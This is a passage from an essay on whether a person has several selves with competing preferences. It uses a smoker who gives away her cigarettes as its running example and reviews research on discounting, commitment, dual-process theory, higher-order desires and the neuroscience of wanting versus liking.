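They cited a brain-imaging experiment by Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen (2004), in which subjects chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Parts of the limbic system and connected regions, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the rewards was available immediately. Areas of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delays, and were relatively more active when subjects chose the later reward. McClure and his colleagues inferred that the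 brain has two valuation systems, an impatient one corresponding to β and a patient one corresponding to δ.

But an immediate reward is usually worth more to the person choosing it, so a region that tracked the value of every reward would also respond more strongly to immediate ones. To test this, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) estimated each subject's discount curve from his or her choices. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value that the curve assigned to the delayed reward. These were much the same regions that had seemed to respond only to immediate rewards. Kable and Glimcher concluded that these regions form a single system that tracks the value of rewards at all delays.

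Both experiments were small, but the second is stronger evidence because it compares the two explanations directly. It is evidence against the idea that some brain region ignores the future, as the doer does. It doesn't rule out a separate process of self-control, since the prefrontal cortex might influence a single valuation system without assigning values of its own. Even two valuation systems would not amount to two preference-holders, just as two eyes that supply separate signals about distance do not amount to two observers.

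### Who buys commitment?

Economists have often taken demand for commitment as the best behavioral evidence of a planner. They argue that people who pay to restrict their own options must foresee a conflict and have taken a side in it.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a Philippine bank to design a savings account in which customers could lock up their money until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The researchers surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 202 (28 percent) opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested present bias were more likely to open an account. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group.

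That fits the planner-doer model well, but people are not always good at choosing their own restrictions. In another trial, reported in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers chose both an instalment plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose a lot, but 55 percent of the savers defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalties too low. That would mean their planners had underestimated their doers.

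A gym experiment reported in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019; final version 2022) raises a more basic problem. The researchers offered 1,248 people contracts that penalized them for missing an attendance target and gave no financial reward for meeting it. Many accepted, and they exercised more. But the researchers also offered contracts that penalized people for going to the gym too often, and about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less.

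It is hard to see why a planner would want both contracts, and none of the models allows it in the simple case where a person must either go or stay at home. If going is the better plan, she may pay to remove the option of staying at home, but she has no reason to pay to remove the option of going. Someone who wanted to remove either one would rank the menu with both options below each menu with only one, which violates Set Betweenness. Carrera and colleagues also found little association between accepting contracts and measures of time inconsistency. Demand for the contracts fell when they gave people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency.

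The researchers attribute much of the demand to mistaken beliefs and to noise in how people value an unfamiliar contract. They estimate that offering the contracts made participants worse off on balance, and that a simple subsidy for each visit would have raised attendance just as much at a lower social cost. So accepting a commitment is fairly weak evidence of a planner unless the person also turns down the opposite commitment. This problem weakens the Philippine result less than most, because the people who took the account were to some extent those expected to want it under the theory. But the bank didn't offer its clients an account that made saving harder, so nobody knows how many would have opened one.

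### Which self should the law back?

If someone wants to bind herself, the courts may have to decide whether to hold her to the commitment. Schelling asked which self the law should support and doubted that there was a general answer.

Fudenberg and Levine regard the long-run self as the obvious standard of welfare, since it shares all the short-run selves' preferences about the present and also cares about the future. But they assume this agreement about the present, and they admit that the right standard would be less obvious without it. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who always prefers fish for dinner when he shops at three o'clock and always prefers meat by the time he eats. Even if he foresees the change, he has no reason to buy fish unless he also has a reason to think his afternoon preference is the better one.

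In the 1990s, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner refused to rank a person's selves. That seems right for a choice between fish and meat, because there is no reason to favour either preference. It is less convincing when one preference forms while the person's judgement is impaired, as it can be in a severe episode of bipolar disorder.

Some people with the disorder want to consent in advance to hospital admission and treatment that they expect to refuse when ill. A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, lets them do this. It differs from an ordinary advance directive in that the person can't revoke it during the kind of crisis she wrote it for (*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, 2022). Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, with revisions in 2020 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding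 directives*, 2023). German law had no explicit provision for them in 2022. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows people to refuse treatment in advance, but *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* (2020) cites two surveys in which only about 10 and 6 percent of people with the disorder had done so.

Far more people like the idea. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analyzed a 2017 survey of people on a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis, 719 (77 percent) thought it a good idea for a care plan to stand even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Ninety rejected it. The researchers then examined the written reasons of 565 people. Of the 463 supporters among them, 89 percent said illness distorted their thinking. One supporter who already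 had such an arrangement wrote that it "gives back the power to me."

Experience of coercion doesn't seem to have reduced support. Of these supporters, 36 percent had been through compulsory detention, compared with 25 percent of the 65 opponents. But fewer than 6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and its question began with the remark that some people thought the statement a good idea. Most respondents were probably also fairly well when they answered. If so, the survey mainly recorded the views of the self who would sign the directive and provides little evidence about the self who would have to live under it.

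The opponents often defended that other self. Forty percent of them said that their thinking when unwell was still valid, and one described being happy and productive when manic. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes a similar view and wants to abolish involuntary treatment, although it also supports people's right to plan ahead. Unlike a person with dementia, someone with bipolar disorder usually recovers and can say whether she is glad that doctors overruled her. Ahab could do the same, but Schelling doubted that his thanks would settle whose preferences should count.

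Most respondents, for and against, seem to have assumed that doctors would enforce a directive only once the patient had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Loss of capacity is a good reason to follow the directive, and following it then doesn't require ranking two competent selves. That reason doesn't support the smoker's friend, because the smoker can still decide for herself at nine o'clock. The difficult cases come early in an episode, when treatment might prevent the most harm but the patient may still have capacity. Some scholars would enforce the directive even if the patient does. They would be overriding a competent refusal, so they would need to explain why the person who signed should outrank the person now objecting.

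## Fast processes, deliberation and endorsed desires

One possible explanation is that the person who signed had thought the matter through, while the person now objecting is only reacting. Someone might similarly advise the smoker's friend to side with the woman who reflects, against the craving. This advice draws on a popular theory in psychology that people think in two ways, one quick and automatic and the other slow and deliberate.

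### Two types of process

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. In the terms used in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013), a Type 1 process produces the quick answer and a Type 2 process corrects it.

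Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by its reliance on working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind while using it, and by hypothetical thinking, in which a person keeps a supposition apart from what she actually believes. Type 1 processing needs no working memory and is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever something triggers it. Other familiar contrasts, such as fast against slow or biased against correct, are typical of the two types but don't define them, since an expert can be quick and right and a slow reasoner can be wrong. Evans and Stanovich think that Type 1 processes supply a default response, which Type 2 processes sometimes change.

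Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised the labels System 1 and System 2. Stanovich had used them in 1999, but he and Evans later replaced them with Type 1 and Type 2 because the old labels suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems. Type 1 processing includes many different processes, from recognising a face to using a practised skill. Kahneman warned readers that the two systems were fictitious characters, which he used because stories about agents are easier to follow.

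The theory describes how a person arrives at a response and doesn't mention preferences, so it would take a further claim to say that two preference-holders are at work. A chess player may see one move at a glance and find another by calculation, but she wants to win either way. The woman at nine o'clock uses working memory and hypothetical thinking to decide which shop is likely to be open. Most Type 1 processes also fail the three tests as clearly as the blink reflex does. A craving may do better because it returns night after night and leads her to plan, but being automatic doesn't help it pass.

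### Disputes about the division

Even the more modest claim about processes has critics. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that psychologists had wrongly bundled four distinctions together: whether a process is conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient. Nobody had shown that these features go together, and in some cases they clearly don't. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear intentionally but with hardly any effort or attention.

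Pennycook and colleagues (2018), including Evans, Stanovich and Wim De Neys, replied that the theory needs only one defining feature, which doesn't have to correlate with the others. Melnikoff and Bargh, in *The Insidious Number Two*, answered that a defining feature correlated with nothing else could not predict anything. They also quoted passages in which their opponents still described Type 1 processing as fast and undemanding. They seem right about this habit, but their claim that the theory would make no predictions is too strong. If a task relies on working memory, giving people a long number to remember should change how they perform it. The experiment with chocolate cake and fruit salad used this reasoning.

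De Neys himself has since criticised the theory. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2022), he attacks the assumption that some responses are available only through deliberation. In some experiments, people must answer a problem almost at once and can then reconsider for as long as they like. Many who end up with the right price for the ball had it the first time. The assumption also makes it hard to explain why anyone starts deliberating. If intuition can't produce the correct answer, it is unclear how a person would know to check her first answer. Low, Butterfill and Michael, in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, reply that research on how people track one another's beliefs provides abundant evidence for the assumption. De Neys still thinks there are two types of process. But if intuition and deliberation often produce the same responses, the friend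 can't assume that a quick response is short-sighted or that a considered one is prudent.

### Genes and persons

Stanovich has a different reason for distrusting automatic responses. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he starts from Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as vehicles that genes build and that carry those genes into the next generation. What helps the genes may harm the organism. For example, a honeybee that stings an intruder usually dies, but the sting protects its relatives in the hive.

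Natural selection has given humans both fixed responses to particular triggers and general goals, along with the intelligence to pursue those goals. Stanovich argues that the fixed responses are more likely to sacrifice a person's interests, because they run regardless of what else she wants. A sudden attraction may push a man to risk his marriage and his job for the kind of affair that could have left his ancestors more descendants. Deliberation lets him notice the conflict and refuse. People who use contraception go further, enjoying sex while preventing the reproduction that its pleasure evolved to promote.

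Stanovich accepts that most automatic goals benefit the person too, as when she pulls her hand away from a fire. He also accepts that reflective goals can be harmful, because people absorb ideas that spread well whether or not they benefit their believers. A suicide bomber, for example, may have deliberated for months. So the argument gives people a reason to examine where their desires came from, but it doesn't support deliberation in every case.

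It also fits the smoker badly. Nicotine doesn't help her genes spread, while her wish to see her children grow up is what natural selection would favour. Few people would think less of that wish after learning where it came from. And even if a desire helps her genes spread but harms her, she has no second party's interests to weigh against her own, because nothing is good or bad for a gene in the sense that the third test requires.

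### The argument for deliberation

The case for treating the deliberating part as the person's representative needs something like the following premises.

1. When a person's reflective and automatic responses conflict, the reflective one takes account of more of what she cares about.
2. What she really prefers is whatever she would rank higher after taking everything she cares about into account.
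3. If her reflection were free of errors, it would produce one coherent ranking of her options.
4. She identifies with that ranking, and not with the impulses that conflict with it.

The ranking would then be her own, and a contrary impulse would be interference that her friend has no more reason to act on than static on a faulty telephone line.

The second premise is close to the philosopher Daniel Hausman's definition of a preference as a person's total comparative evaluation of two options. The other premises are more doubtful. Economists have relied especially on the idea that error-free reflection would be coherent, usually without defending it.

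### What remains when the errors are gone

In a 1990 experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and asked at which prices they would sell it. Both groups faced the same choice, since every student would leave with either a mug or some money. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is mistaken.

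Many behavioural economists respond to such findings by trying to infer what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it treats each human as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this model, the shell distorts what the agent wants, and the economist's job is to identify the undistorted preferences.

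They test the idea on Joe, who picks cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations, and so knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts and his values settle which is better, he will choose it wherever it is on the counter. If they don't, he has no ranking of the two, only Joe's inclination towards whatever is in front, and he makes no error of reasoning by following it. In that case, removing Joe's errors does not uncover a stable preference, because Joe never had one.

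If a rational agent must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could make up a ranking to comply, but Joe would not have held that ranking all along.

A real case is Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, who considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
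- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Like many people, Savage preferred the certain sum in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. These preferences together violated his own theory, under which people should maximise expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000), and the second implies the reverse.

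Savage redescribed both choices as a draw from a hundred lottery tickets and saw that the options in each choice differed only if one of eleven particular tickets was drawn. He asked himself whether he would swap a guaranteed $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he changed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues do not object to this, but they point out that he had only consulted his inclination in a third situation and used it to overrule one of the other two. Another careful reasoner could have trusted a different inclination and reached a different ranking.

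Dual-process theory doesn't supply the missing agent. Infante and colleagues note that deliberation probably evolved later than automatic processing and may mainly help when automatic processing runs into difficulty. If so, there is no obvious reason to think deliberation can produce a full set of preferences by itself.

Infante and colleagues do accept that a household is making a mistake if it pays more than it needs to for identical electricity, and they think two-system models may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. The smoker is therefore a more promising case for purification than Joe. But at nine she is paying attention and knows the medical facts, so the only flaw left to remove is her lack of self-control. Before calling it that, the friend must decide which of the smoker's desires should be in control.

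Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without the psychologically implausible assumption of an inner agent. He bases it on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how she reasons). But inconsistent attitudes can usually be repaired in several ways, which leaves the problem of choosing one. A student could become consistent by valuing the mug at three dollars on both occasions, or at seven.

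### Frankfurt's addicts

If coherence can't pick out a person's real preference, perhaps her own attitude to her desires can. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed this idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Besides wanting things, people have higher-order desires, which are desires about which desires should move them to act.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He has a higher-order desire for the wish to abstain to win. Frankfurt thinks that when this addict takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own will moved him. The willing addict has an equally strong craving but is glad of it, and would try to restore it if it began to fade. He couldn't stop if he tried, but the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, also wants both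 to take the drug and to abstain, but doesn't care which desire prevails.

Two people can crave the same drug equally and take it equally often, but differ in whether they endorse the craving. Neither needs to have two selves, since one person can have both a desire for the drug and a desire about that desire.

Some economists have adopted the idea and call it meta-preferences. In 1974 the philosopher and decision theorist Richard Jeffrey gave the example of a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. With S for smoking and A for abstaining, the smoker holds both S ≻ A and (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A). These are consistent because the first ranks actions and the second ranks preferences. The economist David George thought this approach better than a multiple-self model because it keeps a single individual. But it describes the conflict without explaining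 why it arises or how the person might manage it, which models of discounting and of planners are at least meant to do.

Gary Watson raised the main objection to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975). A higher-order desire is still a desire, and being about another desire doesn't give it authority over that desire. If the addict's wish to abstain needs the backing of a second-order desire to count as what he really wants, that second-order desire would seem to need the backing of a third-order one, and so on without end. If the series can stop at the second level, it isn't clear why it couldn't stop at the first.

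Watson's own solution was to look to what a person values, meaning what she judges worth pursuing, instead of what she merely wants. He later admitted that this doesn't always work either. People sometimes wholeheartedly do something they don't judge best, because it is fun or thrilling, without feeling that an alien force is moving them.

Frankfurt answered that a person can stop the regress by committing herself without reservation, much as someone checking a sum can stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. Michael Bratman, whose account of plans treats resolutions as the work of a single agent, thinks that people have policies about which desires to treat as reasons. The smoker may have a policy of giving no weight to cravings when she decides what to do. Bratman thinks this policy has authority because it ties her decisions together over months and years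 and helps make them the decisions of one continuing person. Since the policy doesn't need approval from a higher level, the regress never begins.

That also helps with a difficulty about time. At breakfast the smoker doesn't want her craving to move her. If she still feels that way at nine that night, she resembles the unwilling addict, and her friend has some reason to keep the cigarettes. But her higher-order desire may have changed along with her craving, so that by nine she is content to want a cigarette. On Frankfurt's theory, the answer then changes between breakfast and nine. On Bratman's, we can still ask whether she has given up her policy or is only failing to follow it that night, though her friend may find it hard to tell.

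### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery on a raft down the Mississippi. As they near a free state, Huck's conscience troubles him. He has grown up believing that Jim is the property of Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and that helping him get away is theft. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it. But when two men looking for runaway slaves ask about his companion, he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

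Jonathan Bennett argued in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) that Huck's sympathy in this episode defeated a bad morality that Huck sincerely held and had no arguments against. Bennett concluded that people should sometimes revise their principles in light of their sympathies. But he regarded the sympathy as a feeling, not a response to reasons.

Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself during their time on the raft. He can't put this into words and doesn't consider it when he deliberates, but it is why he can't hand Jim over. If she is right, Huck's impulse reflected more of what he knew and cared about than his deliberation did, which contradicts the first premise of the argument for deliberation.

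Huck's choice is a moral one, so it arguably reveals little about what is good for him. Arpaly's example of Emily is about a person's own good. Emily has always judged that she should take a doctorate in chemistry, but as a graduate student she becomes restless and unhappy. She is responding to real signs that the life doesn't suit her, though she doesn't recognise them as such. She leaves and thinks herself irrational for doing so. A friend who had promised to hold her to her considered plan would have done her a disservice by keeping that promise.

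These cases are less of a problem for Bratman than they might seem, because he is explaining what it takes to govern oneself. He can say that Huck failed to govern himself but still did the right thing. This is less helpful to the smoker's friend, who wanted to know which desire to support.

### Where observers find the true self

Readers find it easy to say that the real Huck is the one who protects Jim. In two studies of such judgements, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second study also showed that the answers depended on the participants' own moral values.

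In the best-known example from this research, a man is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals are more likely to attribute the attraction to his true self, while conservatives are more likely to attribute the belief. In their third study, Newman and colleagues tested whether this is simply because liberals identify people with their feelings and conservatives identify them with their convictions. They found that people tended to see the good side as the true self whether a belief or a feeling was responsible for the behaviour.

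Shuk Ching Lee and Gilad Feldman repeated the first two studies with a larger sample and a plan registered in advance. Participants judged whether another person's moral improvement or decline reflected that person's true self. FORRT's replication database lists the result as successful in its entry *Value Judgments and the True Self*. When participants had to choose between answers, the direction of the change accounted for about 20 percent of the relevant variation (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 23), compared with 39 percent (25 to 51) in the original. The effect is probably real but much smaller than it first appeared. The replicators' *Reply to decision letter #372* reports that morally neutral changes scored lower on the true-self measure than either good or bad ones, so observers think bad behaviour reveals something about a person, though less than good behaviour does.

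*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes* found the tendency even among people with a low opinion of humanity, and also in three cultures that emphasize relationships more than individual independence.

Observers' moral views also influence judgements that sound purely psychological, such as whether someone is happy, what she values, and whether she has shown weakness of will. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2015) reports five experiments testing whether beliefs about the true self explain these differences, and concludes that they do. A friend who says that a smoker "gave in" may think he is only describing her, but he might not have used those words about a desire he approved of.

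These experiments show that when someone decides on another person's behalf, a strong sense of siding with that person's true self is poor evidence of which desire to follow, because the decision-maker would probably have that sense about whichever desire they favoured. The person's own account of which desires they want to act on is better evidence, especially if they have given it at different times and in different moods. The experiments don't show that nobody has a true self, or that observers always misidentify it. They also mostly concern brief descriptions of strangers, whereas a friend or a doctor knows far more about the person.

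The friend could also change the example. Suppose that at breakfast, after much thought, a woman resolves to stop speaking to her sister, whose marriage their church condemns. She gives her friend her phone and tells him to keep it that evening, whatever she says. At nine she misses her sister and asks for the phone back. If he would return the phone but keep the cigarettes, he is relying on his views about sisters and smoking, not on a rule that favours reflection over impulse. He may well be right about both, but then he has to defend them as views about what is good for her.

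## Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued for more than thirty years that different brain systems produce the pull of a reward and the pleasure of it. They call the pull wanting and the pleasure liking. Wanting in this sense is narrower than in everyday use, and means the attraction that a reward, or a cue associated with it, exerts on behaviour at a given moment. People can feel this attraction while believing that the reward isn't worth having, and sometimes they act on it without feeling it at all. If the friend bases his view of what is good for the smoker on what she enjoys, then on their account he can't safely infer that she likes smoking from how insistently she asks for a cigarette.

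### Measuring the pull and the pleasure

Rats can't report what they enjoy, so researchers infer it from their reactions to tastes. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar expressions. Experimenters count a rat's tongue protrusions and paw licks as signs of liking, and its gapes and headshakes as signs of disgust. A tube delivers the liquid straight into the rat's mouth, so even a rat that makes no effort to get it can react to the taste. To measure wanting, researchers observe how readily an animal approaches a reward or works for it, such as by running down an alley or climbing over a barrier.

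The facial reactions don't prove that a rat feels pleasure, because rats still make them after surgery that cuts the forebrain off from the brainstem. But much like human pleasure, the reactions change when the body's needs change or when a rat learns to avoid a taste.

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, produced pleasure. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he thought so too. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed his mind. A toxin destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they reacted with normal expressions to sugar water in their mouths. They could also learn to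 dislike a sweet taste, so their expressions weren't stuck.

Too much dopamine increases effort but, again, has little effect on pleasure. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that raised the dopamine between their brain cells by 70 percent. They left the start of a runway sooner than ordinary mice, paused less on the way to a sweet reward and were harder to distract. When they tasted sugar, they showed no more signs of liking it than ordinary mice did.

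Much of this evidence comes from Berridge's laboratory and its collaborators, so it helps that other researchers have tested the idea. Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without Dopamine*, found that mice unable to make dopamine still preferred sugar. In a later experiment, described in *Dopamine in the Brain*, such mice learned where to find food in a maze after caffeine got them moving. They showed this learning only on another day, when a drug had restored their dopamine.

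*Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) describes the systems behind wanting as large and robust, and those behind liking as smaller. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) locates the liking systems partly in "hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in a rat's brain.

Researchers still disagree about what dopamine contributes. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments in which changing dopamine altered how hard animals would work for the better of two foods, but not which they preferred when both were free. Dopamine may therefore mainly make animals less sensitive to effort, rather than make rewards more attractive. On either interpretation, dopamine isn't the source of pleasure, and how hard an animal works for a reward is a poor measure of how much the animal enjoys it.

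### Attraction to unpleasant things

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether animals want only what they have enjoyed before. They taught rats that a metal lever signalled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever. The experimenters then injected them with drugs that imitate a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted that much salt without disgust.

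So wanting doesn't have to come from remembered pleasure. But the experiment doesn't separate wanting from *present* liking, because over 80 percent of the rats also made some expressions of liking at the lever. They also liked the salt water when it came.

*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) describes an experiment that separates wanting from liking. The researchers altered neurons in part of rats' amygdalas so that laser light would activate them, then switched on the laser whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a rod that gave electric shocks. Ordinary rats touch such a rod once or twice and then keep away. These rats flinched at each shock as the others did, but soon returned, and some chewed the rod. They also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

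Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, tested whether the rats put up with the shocks because the laser felt good, by letting them switch it on without going near the rod. About 40 percent didn't bother, yet the rod attracted them nearly as strongly as it did the rest. Rats in the two groups that developed the attraction took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than 2 for controls, and climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. Nothing in their behaviour suggests that they enjoyed the shocks, though it is hard to rule out every hidden pleasure.

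### Incentive sensitisation

According to Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, first published in 1993, repeated use of an addictive drug makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and its cues. This sensitisation can last for years after they stop. In their theory, dopamine produces wanting but not liking, so sensitised people want the drug more and more without enjoying it any more than before. They can therefore relapse long after withdrawal is over, when the sight of a lighter or a familiar street sets off a craving.

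In the review, Robinson and Berridge stress that liking needn't decline. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. So people who want a drug badly may also enjoy it, but their wanting doesn't grow in step with their enjoyment.

In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and said that both were worthless. They often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. This is probably the clearest human case of wanting without conscious desire, though the dose was far below what anyone would buy.

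The most persuasive evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine cells die. Patients low on dopamine can be apathetic about food but still rate milkshakes as highly as anyone else. Some medicines for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 percent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, sometimes leading to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sex. Other patients crave the dopamine-raising drug L-dopa itself and may visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions, but they don't like the drug more than other patients do. The patients took these drugs to treat a movement disorder, not because they were already inclined to gamble, so the drugs are very likely the cause of these urges and cravings. Most patients don't become compulsive, so the theory has to assume that some people are more vulnerable than others.

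### What an addict's purchase expresses

Economists have a much simpler account. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that addicts plan their consumption like anyone else. Past smoking builds up a stock, S, that fades at a rate δ per period and grows with current smoking, c:

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + cₜ

A larger stock of past smoking makes the smoker worse off but makes the next cigarette more valuable to her. Suppose a new smoker values an evening at 10 without a cigarette and 11 with one. After years of smoking, she might value it at 4 without and 8 with. Both evenings are now worse, but the gain from a cigarette has risen from 1 to 4. Becker and Murphy's consumer foresees this and starts smoking only if she expects the early benefits, perhaps during a bad year, to outweigh the later harm, which she discounts.

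On this account, a purchase expresses the preference of the whole person, and the friend should hand over the packet. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy supported the theory in 1994 with evidence that people smoke less when they expect cigarettes to cost more later. But Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2001 that smokers with present bias would also respond to expected prices in this way. Present bias also explains why the woman gave her cigarettes away at breakfast, which Becker and Murphy's consumer would have no reason to do.

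The psychologist Gene Heyman also regards addiction as a choice, but not a good one. In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), he cites large American surveys in which most people who had once been dependent on illegal drugs no longer were by their thirties, usually without treatment. They often stopped for ordinary reasons such as money, work and family. Heyman thinks people become addicted because they compare the options one occasion at a time, as Ainslie's Saturday drinker would if he had no rule. So the purchase expresses the addict's preference about tonight, but it is little evidence of which life she would choose.

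Robinson and Berridge agree that addicts respond to incentives and often resist. They still call addiction compulsive, because a craving "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it", as extreme hunger does. A starving man may refuse food several times, but few could refuse it every time. They add that many people who quit may never have become strongly sensitised. That may be true, but it makes the theory too easy to defend unless researchers can identify sensitised people without waiting to see who quits. Measuring the brain's response to drug cues might eventually let them do this.

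Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel turned the research on wanting into an economic model in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). Their consumer is normally in a "cold" mode, in which she chooses according to her preferences, including whether to go to a party where others will be smoking. A cue there may push her into a "hot" mode, in which she smokes regardless of her preferences. The more she has smoked before, the more likely this is. Her purchases therefore express her preferences only when she is in the cold mode, and those she makes in the hot mode are mistakes. A tax makes these mistakes more expensive but can't deter them, whereas fewer cues or better treatment could prevent them.

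This fits the breakfast request well. It is less convincing about the hot mode, since real addicts still respond to prices and threats during a craving. At nine o'clock, the woman might wait an hour for her cigarette if offered ten pounds. Her friend also can't observe which mode she is in, and if he infers the hot mode from her request for a cigarette, he has assumed what he needed to find out.

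### Wanted, enjoyed or judged good

The friend could try to give the smoker what she wants in Berridge and Robinson's sense, what she would enjoy, or what she judges good. He can't work out any one of these from the other two.

Robinson and Berridge report that flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes during a long flight but start to crave them as landing approaches. Each attendant would presumably enjoy a cigarette as much in the middle of the flight, and their opinion of smoking is unlikely to change before landing. So someone who knew how much an attendant enjoyed smoking and what they thought of it could still be wrong about how strongly the attendant wanted to smoke at a given moment.

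Enjoyment can vary while craving and judgement stay the same. Two smokers may crave cigarettes equally and both think they should quit, though one still savours every cigarette and the other hasn't enjoyed them for years. Smokers who crave and enjoy cigarettes equally may also disagree about whether smoking is worth the risk. A woman of ninety may have decided that it is, while a mother of small children has decided that it isn't. They differ much as Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts do.

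The request at nine is good evidence of wanting but rather weak evidence of anything else. Wanting seems to matter least in itself of the three, because it is hard to see what the cocaine users gained from pressing a button that gave them nothing they could notice. Enjoyment surely counts for something, though how much enjoyment a lifetime of smoking contains depends on how pleasures add up over time. Her judgement has the best claim to settle the matter, since it can take both craving and pleasure into account, but it can be mistaken, as someone may judge out of guilt that she ought to give up a harmless pleasure.

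### The wanting system and the three tests

The system that produces wanting doesn't obviously have lasting goals of its own. Warlow and colleagues found that rats choosing between sugar and cocaine took whichever one was paired with the laser about 87 percent of the time. When Nguyen and Berridge turned the laser off, one group's contact with the shock rod fell to less than 15 percent of its earlier level. A sensitised craving for nicotine lasts much longer, but even then only a readiness to react may persist between cues.

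The system seems to do better on adapted action, since rats climb barriers and people with addictions find money and dealers in difficult circumstances, though most of this ingenuity comes from abilities that also serve other purposes. The smoker finds an open shop with the same knowledge of the neighbourhood that she would use to find a chemist for a sick child.

The third test is whether frustration is bad for the system itself. If someone had disconnected the cocaine button, the users wouldn't have missed anything, and it is hard to see who else would have. When the smoker does feel a craving, the discomfort is hers, as it was with the nine o'clock self. The discomfort gives her friend a reason to help, perhaps with a nicotine patch.

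### Drugs that reduce craving

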